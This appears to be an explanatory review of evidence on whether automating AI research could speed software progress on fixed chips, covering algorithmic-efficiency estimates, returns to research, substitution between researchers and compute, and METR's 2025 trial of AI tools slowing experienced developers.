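*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, gives a widely used estimate of how quickly the training compute needed to predict text equally well has fallen, based on 231 models from 2012 to 2023. As Tadepalli reports, the compute required halved every 8.4 months, so software became about 2.7 times more efficient each year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3).

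Other estimates hold something else constant. OpenAI and, later, Erdil and Besiroglu measured the compute needed to recognise images at a given accuracy. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running freely downloadable models that reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Cottier and colleagues (2025) tracked the unadjusted price of reaching a given score across several benchmarks. The yearly rates in the table are converted from the figures that Forethought and Tadepalli give for these studies.

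| What stays fixed | Period | Efficiency gain per year | What else the measure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition accuracy (OpenAI) | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | |
| Image-recognition accuracy (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | |
| Accuracy at predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | Better training data |
| Score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | Extra compute spent on training |
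| Language-model performance, by cost of use | From late 2021 | About 10 times | Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins |
| Benchmark score, by raw price | Varies | 9 to 900 times | All of the above |

The fastest rates are poor measures of software progress because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or a company accepts a lower profit. They fall too when a developer makes a small model that is cheaper to run, by training it for longer than usual or on the outputs of a larger model. According to figures Tadepalli cites, cutting inference compute tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. On a fixed stock of chips, the extra training compute would have to come from some other use.

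The slower rates probably miss real improvements, because how well a model predicts text is a poor measure of how well it follows instructions or uses tools. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after the main training phase were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute in particular areas, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase. Such gains are hard to add up because an improvement may help with one kind of task but not another.

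Two studies of the same task can disagree by enough to change the conclusion. OpenAI found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, while the later study found that it doubled every nine months. With the slower rate and the same growth in research input, the computer-vision estimate of r would fall from 1.44 to about 0.8.

### Gains that grow with training compute

All of these rates describe a period in which developers were training ever larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated how much that growth in model size mattered. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the compute used for leading models.

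They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli attributes a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only about 2.6, or 9% a year, to changes that helped equally at every scale. Someone training a small model throughout those years would therefore have seen far less software progress than a leading laboratory did.

Growth in compute can look like a steady flow of new ideas. Suppose a new model design is no better than the old one in small training runs, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. Leading developers have increased training compute by about 4.5 times a year. At that rate, the design's advantage grows by 57% a year, even if nobody discovers anything else. Measured software efficiency therefore rises until compute stops growing.

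An automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would keep the advantage its software already had at that scale, but it would lose the further gains that came from moving to larger scales. Forethought raises a related concern that each increase in compute may have opened up new, easy improvements that nobody could have used before. With fixed chips, researchers would have to keep searching at a scale where others had already found the easiest ones.

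If software on fixed chips improved by only 9% a year with past research effort, r would be well below 1. Measuring research effort by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which grew about 140% a year, would give an r of about 0.1. Using research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, which grew about 23% a year, would give about 0.4.

That is probably too pessimistic. Progress at small scales has been slow partly because researchers focused on larger ones. A lab that expects several times more compute next year has good reason to look for methods that work best at larger scales, and less reason to improve training at today's scale. If compute had stayed fixed, the same researchers might have looked for different improvements and found more of them.

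The reply is limited because researchers with small budgets had good reason to improve small models, and their work was available to everyone else. It also can't show how much researchers would have found by looking elsewhere. The 9% rate is best treated as a low estimate for fixed chips, and the 2.7-fold rate as somewhat too high.

### Progress from better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Researchers who compare finished models can easily confuse the two. If a newer model matches an older one with a third of the compute, the cause could be a better training method, cleaner data, or both.

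Some improvements in data are also hard to repeat. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicate text from web pages, an easy gain that AI research has already used up.

How much the argument lowers r depends on where better data comes from. Suppose half of the 2.7-fold yearly gain, measured in doublings, came from data that companies bought from human experts or collected from users. An automated laboratory could not get more of that data just by running more AI workers. If research input grew as fast as staff at leading laboratories, r would fall from about 1.2 to 0.6 when counting only the gains that AI researchers could continue on their own.

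But AI systems can also improve data by filtering existing text, writing new problems, checking answers and building practice environments for other models. If most improvements in data come from such work, data progress stays inside the feedback loop and the lower estimate doesn't apply. This work uses inference compute, which an automated laboratory also needs to run its AI researchers.

The experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest a limit to Millidge's argument, at least for predicting text. The rate found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compounds to a gain in the tens of thousands over roughly the same years. Measured in doublings, a 6,930-fold gain from identified innovations would explain most of that, leaving less than a tenfold gain for data and everything else. The comparison is rough because much of the 6,930-fold figure is extrapolated, and it is weak evidence about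 newer models, which depend heavily on training after the text-prediction phase.

### Counting the people who contributed

Estimates of r depend as much on how research input is measured as on how efficiency is measured. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of input, such as the number of people working on the leading projects, often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. Faster input growth gives a lower estimate of r for the same amount of progress.

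The next table divides four rates of software progress by three measures of research input that Tadepalli discusses. The combined measure in the last column gives compute about two-thirds of the weight and staff one-third, based on what laboratories spend on each. The periods don't match exactly, so the ratios only illustrate how much the choice of measure matters.

| Software efficiency gain per year | r with AI sector staff (up 23% a year) | r with leading laboratories' staff (up 140%) | r with staff and compute combined (up about 220%) |
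|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2.7 times | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 times | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 11 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

With software improving 2.7-fold a year, r can be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.8. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, using the number of laboratory staff to measure research effort and pooling several rates of progress. The argument for counting laboratory staff is that laboratories develop and test the leading models. But laboratories also use ideas published by universities and other companies, and some of their new employees were already doing AI research before they joined. Counting only laboratory staff therefore probably overstates how quickly research effort grew, and understates r.

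Measuring research effort by headcount also assumes that all researchers are equally productive. If a rapidly growing field hires people who are less able or less experienced than its existing staff, doubling the staff less than doubles the research effort. Correcting for this would raise r. Correcting for better tools and more compute per person would lower r, because they let each researcher contribute more.

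### Researchers and compute grew together

The main difficulty is that the number of researchers and the amount of compute both grew quickly, so even with perfect counts, it would be hard to tell from the historical record which one produced the progress.

Suppose software became 2.7 times more efficient each year while a laboratory's staff grew 2.3-fold and its research compute 3.7-fold, roughly the rates that Tadepalli takes from Ho and Whitfill for OpenAI. These rates are consistent with different values of r, depending on how much of the efficiency gain came from labour and how much from compute. If it all came from labour, r is about 1.2 and software progress could accelerate without more chips. If two-thirds came from compute and the elasticity of substitution σ between research labour and compute is 1, r for the combined input is about 0.9 and the return to extra labour alone is about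 0.3. If it all came from compute, adding labour has no effect.

Additional years of data add less information when two quantities rise together. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between productivity and the number of researchers in the US economy. As a result, 66 years of observations were only about as informative as three uncorrelated observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could still estimate the ratio r if they assumed that research had some effect, but the data alone did not reliably rule out an effect of zero. The chess data did rule it out, with a p-value of 0.004, partly because testing rose and fell while efficiency kept improving.

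Rapid progress may cause research effort to rise as well as result from it, because a promising field attracts researchers and money. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that affects progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues could not find one for chess. In AI, a more direct test would be to randomly assign different compute budgets to similar research teams and compare what they discovered.

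### Whether AI researchers would get the same returns

Applying these estimates to AI researchers also extends them far beyond the conditions they came from. In the fields above, research input grew by between a few percent a year and a little more than double. Full automation could increase research labour hundreds of times over in a short period. The size of the initial jump would then depend on λ, which is even less certain than r.

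In the chess estimate, λ is 0.39, so a hundredfold increase in testing would speed up progress only about sixfold. Erdil and colleagues put λ for computer vision at 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.0. A hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress about fourfold at the bottom of that interval and more than 600-fold at the central value. The 600-fold figure is hard to believe, because duplicated work and waiting for the same experiments should keep λ below 1.

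Most efficiency measures track the compute needed to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one. Forethought warns against treating the computer-vision estimate as a direct test of whether progress would accelerate. A laboratory could use a gain in training efficiency to make a more capable model, but the historical data don't show how much more research that model would do.

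Tadepalli objects more broadly to treating research as a single quantity. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is false, a large workforce of mediocre AI researchers would achieve less than the historical r suggests. AI systems with better research taste than any person might achieve more, but there is no historical data on such researchers from which to estimate their returns.

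## Whether research labour can replace compute for experiments

Full automation on a fixed stock of chips could increase research labour a thousandfold without increasing experiment compute. The first attempt to estimate from laboratory data how well labour can replace compute produced two results, one that leaves a software-only intelligence explosion plausible and one that nearly rules it out.

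### How fixed compute can cap research

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For AI research, it gives the research input R that a laboratory gets from experiment compute, K, and research labour, L:

R = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K and L are experiment compute and research labour as multiples of their present levels, so both start at 1. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the start. σ is the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, and ρ is σ rewritten to keep the formula short. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

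If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Eventually only the compute term matters. With compute fixed at K = 1, research input can then never rise above this ceiling:

R_max = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so even unlimited labour can only double research input. At σ of about 0.83, the exponent is 5, and unlimited labour can raise research input by a factor of at most 2^5, or 32. Tom Davidson works through these cases in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He treats R as the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ = 1 in the law of motion.

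The next table shows how much faster software progress becomes as labour grows while the number of chips stays fixed. It is calculated from the formula with equal weights and λ = 1. The last column shows how high r, the return to labour and compute together, must be for progress to keep accelerating once labour has grown 1,000-fold.

| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour | r needed at 1,000 times |
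|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1,001 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 17 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 | 5 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling | 2 |

Progress stops accelerating long before it reaches the ceiling. At the start, a 1% increase in labour raises research input by 0.5%, so r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. At σ = 0.83, once labour has grown 1,000-fold, another 1% raises research input by only about 0.2%, so r has to exceed 5. Research would then be going ten times faster than before automation but probably slowing down.

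The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights given to compute and labour. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of laboratories' research spending, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8. Duplicated work also lowers the ceiling. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, a 32-fold rise in research input speeds up progress only eightfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for software progress to accelerate without limit with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as in the simplest model. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion. These conditions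 apply to the long run, so a σ just below 1 could still allow a large burst of progress first.

### Estimates from other industries

Sceptics often take their value of σ from other parts of the economy. Epoch AI, in a passage quoted by Forethought, cites Oberfield and Raval's (2014) estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI argued that at this value a software-only explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure, but the CES formula can produce something close to it. With σ = 0.71, equal weights and an r of 3, progress stops accelerating once labour has grown 5.7-fold. Across the economic estimates Davidson cites, σ ranges from about 0.45 to 0.87 and the ceilings from about 2 to 100.

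Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research, because in many of them the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while full automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. With equal weights in the formula, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy factory data. With 1,000 times the labour, output rises twofold if σ is 0.5 and 32-fold if σ is 1. The manufacturing estimates are therefore weak evidence that the ceiling is low, and they can't show that it is high either.

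Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ. Davidson cites a hypothesis by Charles Jones that businesses eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. Reorganising an industry can take people decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. They could plan a new way of working that quickly, but they would still need experiments, which are the scarce input, to find out whether it produces better models.

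He also points out that industry estimates describe the effect of adding more workers of the same kind, not smarter or faster ones. Better judgement may make every experiment more valuable, which would act like extra compute and raise the ceiling. Extra speed helps less, since a researcher who thinks 30 times faster still waits just as long for a training run to finish.

### What four laboratories' spending implies

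Whitfill and Wu replaced the industry figures with an estimate from annual data on four AI laboratories: OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the years they list total only 25.

Whitfill and Wu assume that each laboratory buys the mix of staff and research compute that minimises the cost of its research. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the laboratory should then increase its research compute per employee by σ%. They therefore estimated σ by comparing changes in relative prices with changes in compute per employee, allowing for fixed differences between companies.

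Much of the data required guesswork:

- **Staff:** They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from product or operations staff.
- **Wages:** Financial statements gave total staff costs for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay.
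- **Price of compute:** They used rental prices for the chips each company was probably using that year, adjusted for how much calculation a chip can do.
- **Research compute:** They added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each company's notable models, then divided by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year.

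In the baseline version, K is the amount of research compute. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. In the other version, K is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials about as large as the company's main training runs. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

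| Sample or method | σ, research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

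The figures in brackets are standard errors. For the main estimates, they roughly double, to 0.66 and 0.42, after allowing for errors in the underlying data. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, which is below 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of more than 300, so research could still speed up a lot before compute became a hard limit.

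### Why one change reverses the result

The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 300 times as much research compute per employee. Compute per employee has grown much faster than the price of compute fell, which gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.5. The laboratory seems to replace labour readily with cheap compute.

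Now suppose that the laboratory's main training runs also became 300 times larger. A near-frontier experiment then needs 300 times as much compute. Because compute is 10 times cheaper relative to wages, the experiment costs 30 times as much relative to wages. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments per employee as before, despite the higher price. That gives a σ of 0, the value expected if research labour could not replace these experiments at all.

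The disagreement is therefore about whether laboratories bought so much compute because it was cheap or because larger models required larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They think the baseline has somewhat better data, but point out that adjusting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate if the baseline were correct.

This test is less informative than it seems because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one-third of training compute throughout their data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. They acknowledge that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, in research compute per employee and as a control, so adding the control could change the estimate of σ even if the baseline were correct. After the adjustment, the regression essentially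 measures how headcount moved with relative prices, which is weak evidence about the experiments researchers need.

The baseline estimate of σ, 2.58, uses rental prices as the price of experiments. Better software makes each chip more useful, so the effective price of experiments probably fell faster than rental prices. Correcting for this would bring the estimate closer to 1, but not below it. If laboratories also bought compute because their models were growing, the true σ could be even lower.

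### Where laboratories' compute goes

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It estimated the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run from the number of chips (probably between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s) and the length of the run (three to five and a half months). For OpenAI's other released models, it estimated the cost from the amount of computation used in training. The final runs cost about $500 million in total, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion.

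This split casts more doubt on the data Whitfill and Wu used. They assumed that laboratories spend three times as much on training as on research. Epoch AI's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final training runs, so most of what the company called training was probably experimentation or development. Assuming the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed over time, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

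Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a pattern similar to OpenAI's at two Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
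| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. The MiniMax figure depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, which accounts for about 40% of the company's final training compute. Denain and Wu warn that the shares measure spending rather than calculations. Chips are often idle between experiments, so experiments make up a smaller share of calculations than of spending. The other 77% to 90% of spending also includes generating training data and training unreleased models.

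High spending on experiments shows that laboratories find them valuable at current prices. This is some evidence about the weight γ but very little about σ, because a laboratory might spend the same share on compute whether or not it could replace experiments with labour if it had to. The split does show that most experiments are small, since OpenAI's other spending was only about nine times the cost of its final runs, and the company surely tested far more than nine ideas.

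### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that research needs experiments, not compute as such, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. How much this helps depends on p, the number of doublings in useful experiments that a laboratory gets from one doubling of software efficiency. If p is 1, labour and experiments both double when software efficiency does, so research input doubles too. Progress then accelerates whenever r is above 1, whatever the value of σ. If σ and p are both below 1, the number of experiments eventually limits progress, which then accelerates only if r multiplied by p exceeds 1. If p is 0, better software does not raise the ceiling set by compute.

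Whitfill and Wu argue that p could be 0 if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the model being trained. A laboratory normally uses better software to train a more capable model, so its experiments would grow too and cancel out the efficiency gain. If it instead used the better software to train equally capable models with less compute, p would be close to 1, but the laboratory would get more AI researchers rather than better ones.

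One argument for a higher p is that small experiments can help predict the results of large ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, predicting how one design will perform at a larger size is easier than predicting which of two designs will be better. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but fairly small ones at low compute. One small trial could have led researchers to underrate it. Trials at several small sizes might have revealed the trend, but they would have used more compute and left more room for error.

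Laboratories already extrapolate from small experiments, so the starting point includes the current benefit. To raise p during an explosion, AI systems would have to learn from trials that keep shrinking relative to the final model. Laboratories seem reluctant to rely on small trials alone before an expensive run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has called experiments essential before a laboratory commits to a long pretraining run.

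Davidson uses history to argue that software progress doesn't need large experiments. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which progress depends only on such experiments. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, and some of the measured progress came from moving existing designs to larger scales. Neither factor would necessarily keep helping a laboratory that had plenty of AI labour but a fixed stock of chips.

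AI researchers could also choose and design their experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight research problems, allowing each attempt one chip and up to 40 hours of computing. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, reached comparable scores 2.3 times as fast as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A separate AI agent wrote the code in every attempt, so the difference came from choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Better judgement can evidently reduce the compute needed to reach a given result, at least in small experiments.

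A gain of 2.3 raises the ceiling once by that amount, but sustained acceleration requires judgement to keep improving as software does. In the median case of the AI Futures Model, each doubling of software efficiency raises research taste by only about a quarter of a doubling, which is too little to sustain acceleration on its own. If one experiment in ten currently produces a useful result, even perfect selection of experiments would make the same chips at most ten times as productive, unless AI systems also learned to get more from each success.

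Some research might avoid experiments that need a lot of compute. Davidson argues that a laboratory needs only one good way to make progress without them, such as better scaffolding, better data or a new approach to AI. This is a reasonable objection to using a single σ for all research, since labour would move to the areas where compute matters least. But those areas would have to keep producing improvements after thousands of AI researchers had worked on them. Some also use more compute than they appear to, because generating data and testing scaffolding require running models many times.

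In an extreme case, enough AI researchers could replace experiments entirely by working through a neural network's calculations in their heads. Davidson accepts that this would not be feasible. AI researchers themselves run on chips, and using one to simulate a training run would take far more compute than the run itself.

Davidson's last argument is about the maximum speedup. After talking to AI researchers, he considers a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts that it is below 30, so he concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But a guess about the maximum speedup is already a guess about σ, so this adds little independent evidence. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

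He also expects that compute would not block an explosion early on, because σ values of 0.83 and 1 give similar results at first. In the table above, the results are similar for a tenfold increase in labour. At 1,000-fold, which Forethought's other work treats as roughly the starting point for full automation, the pace already differs threefold, and the r needed for acceleration is 5 instead of 2. His conclusion therefore depends on experiments coming to need less compute as well as on a high σ. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defined as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

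### The time a training run takes

Training takes time however much labour a laboratory has. A laboratory with enough chips can run many experiments at once, but it still has to wait for the results of one experiment to choose the next. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly distinguish more time on one chip, which allows more rounds of learning, from a larger cluster, which allows only more experiments in each round.

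Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, which leading models could reach in about 2027, because developers would then do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to train for longer. If each AI system had to finish a nine-month training run before it could help design the next system, even a very large workforce would produce only one or two generations a year.

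Forethought argues that the time needed for training would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because developers choose how long their training runs last. When software is improving quickly, a long run produces a model that is out of date by the time it finishes, so shorter runs become more attractive. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes 20% less time than the one before. In theory, any number of runs could fit into ten months. Each generation of software would have to be 25% more efficient than the last just to keep effective training per run constant.

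The example works only while runs can keep getting shorter. Training is a long series of updates, each dependent on the one before, and each takes the chips some time. Laboratories also test a finished model before relying on it. They could avoid some of this delay by improving scaffolding or fine-tuning an existing model, which usually takes much less time than pretraining. How far a model can improve this way without a new main run is uncertain.

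### Experiments that would measure substitution

Some progress would be possible without new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to staff, data, experiment compute and AI workers. Several years of these figures would let researchers replace the fixed one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume. But the figures would not fully solve the problem, because spending reflects investor enthusiasm and changing plans as well as research needs.

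Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have proposed assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. In the historical data, good researchers usually get more chips, and random assignment would break that link. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, which would provide evidence on p. Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate σ with their own randomized trials.

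To measure σ well, a trial would need to vary compute and labour over a wide range. If the two have equal weights, ten times the labour on fixed compute would raise research input 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5, 3.2-fold if it is 1 and 4.6-fold if it is 2.58. Few companies would give a human team ten times the staff for an experiment. AI agents would be easier to study, since a laboratory can change how many work on a problem and how many chips they share. *TasteVal* does part of this by comparing different researchers under the same compute budget, but it doesn't randomly vary the budget or the number of researchers.

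It would be cheaper to ask research managers to estimate how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, and then with twice the compute. Their answers would give a fair idea of how much each input matters now, but a doubling is too small to reveal σ, just as it is in manufacturing. Questions about larger changes would help more if they covered both a cut and an increase. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that research would continue at 40% of its current speed with a tenth of the compute. The next table, calculated from the CES formula with λ = 1, shows that this guess fits very different values of σ.

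| σ | Compute's weight that fits the guess | Speed with ten times the compute and the same staff | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.2 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 0.34 | 2.0 times | About 200 times |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 times | None |

The same answer about a cut in compute is consistent with either a ceiling of 6 or no ceiling. Asking managers about having ten times more compute would distinguish the two cases, if they could answer accurately. But their answers would still describe human teams of about today's size, and the ceilings concern workforces thousands of times larger.

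Testing whether small experiments predict large ones is harder still because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, a test at the scale of leading models needs enough compute for a leading training run. Only a few laboratories could run this decisive test, and they would have to divert chips from their next model.

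## Randomized experiments on developers' speed

Randomly varying access to AI tools is much cheaper than randomly varying compute budgets. A researcher can randomly assign whether a programmer may use AI on a task, then compare how long the tasks take. These trials measure task speedup, and most cover ordinary programming. They still bear on takeoff forecasts because coding is a large part of AI research. They also show how badly programmers can misjudge their own speed, which matters because many claims about faster research rely on such self-estimates.

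In the best-known trial, run by METR in early 2025, AI made experienced programmers slower. A follow-up later that year suggested that AI sped programmers up, but many avoided working without it, and METR no longer trusts the design to measure the size of the effect.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects had very high standards for new code, and averaged about ten years in age and 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

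Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces where possible. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, AI couldn't inflate the results by leading developers to break one piece of work into several. Randomizing tasks rather than developers meant the same people worked under both conditions, so the comparison didn't depend on two groups being equally skilled.

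On tasks assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. On the other tasks, they could use no generative AI except what search engines run in the background. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

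Developers reported their own hours, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues corrected for the fact that the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions. Since the interval nearly reaches zero, the trial is stronger evidence against a large speedup in this setting than for a large slowdown.

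The interval also covers only chance variation within this one setting. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeated trials might find if their results varied as much as trials in medicine and economics do. The plausible results range from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, with a 66% to 79% probability of a slowdown. Much of that width comes from the assumption borrowed from those fields, but a single trial of 16 developers can't show that the assumption is wrong.

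### The gap between perceived and actual speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The outside experts whom Becker and colleagues asked were even further off: the 34 economists predicted a 39% cut on average, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they took 80 minutes with AI but actually took 119. The measured speedup was therefore 0.84, compared with the 1.25 they believed.

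The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time tasks actually took, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to judge from experience because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with AI and without it.

AI also changed how the developers spent their time. METR staff labelled screen recordings and kept the 74 that passed their checks, which covered 84 hours. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and perhaps they mistook easier work for faster work. But Nate Rush, one of the researchers, says in Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that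 the study does not fully explain the gap.

The gap between perceived and measured speedup weakens any evidence that relies on people estimating their own speedup, including laboratories' reports about their staff and the survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026. It doesn't provide a correction factor for those estimates, because the developers in the trial used early-2025 tools on code they knew very well, and because people may judge a large speedup more accurately than a small slowdown.

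### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence that five of them contributed:

- **Overoptimism:** Developers could have stopped using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they thought it was helping.
- **Familiarity with the code:** The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers rated themselves as more experienced.
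- **Large, complex projects:** Developers said that AI made stray edits in other parts of the code, which took time to find and remove.
- **Unreliable output:** Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Checking and cleaning up its output took about 9% of their time.
- **Unwritten knowledge:** AI did not know, for example, which odd-looking line an older version of the software still needed.

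The evidence went against six other explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings, and other ways of measuring time gave similar results. Most developers used models that were at the frontier at the time.

The remaining ten explanations are unresolved. The most important for interpreting the result is that developers may have done more work on each task when they had AI. With it, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour that a task was predicted to take. If the extra lines were useful, the slowdown exaggerates the loss in output. However, if this explanation were right, developers who said AI had expanded their tasks should have slowed down more than the others, and they slowed down less. Lack of practice with Cursor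 is another possibility, but developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

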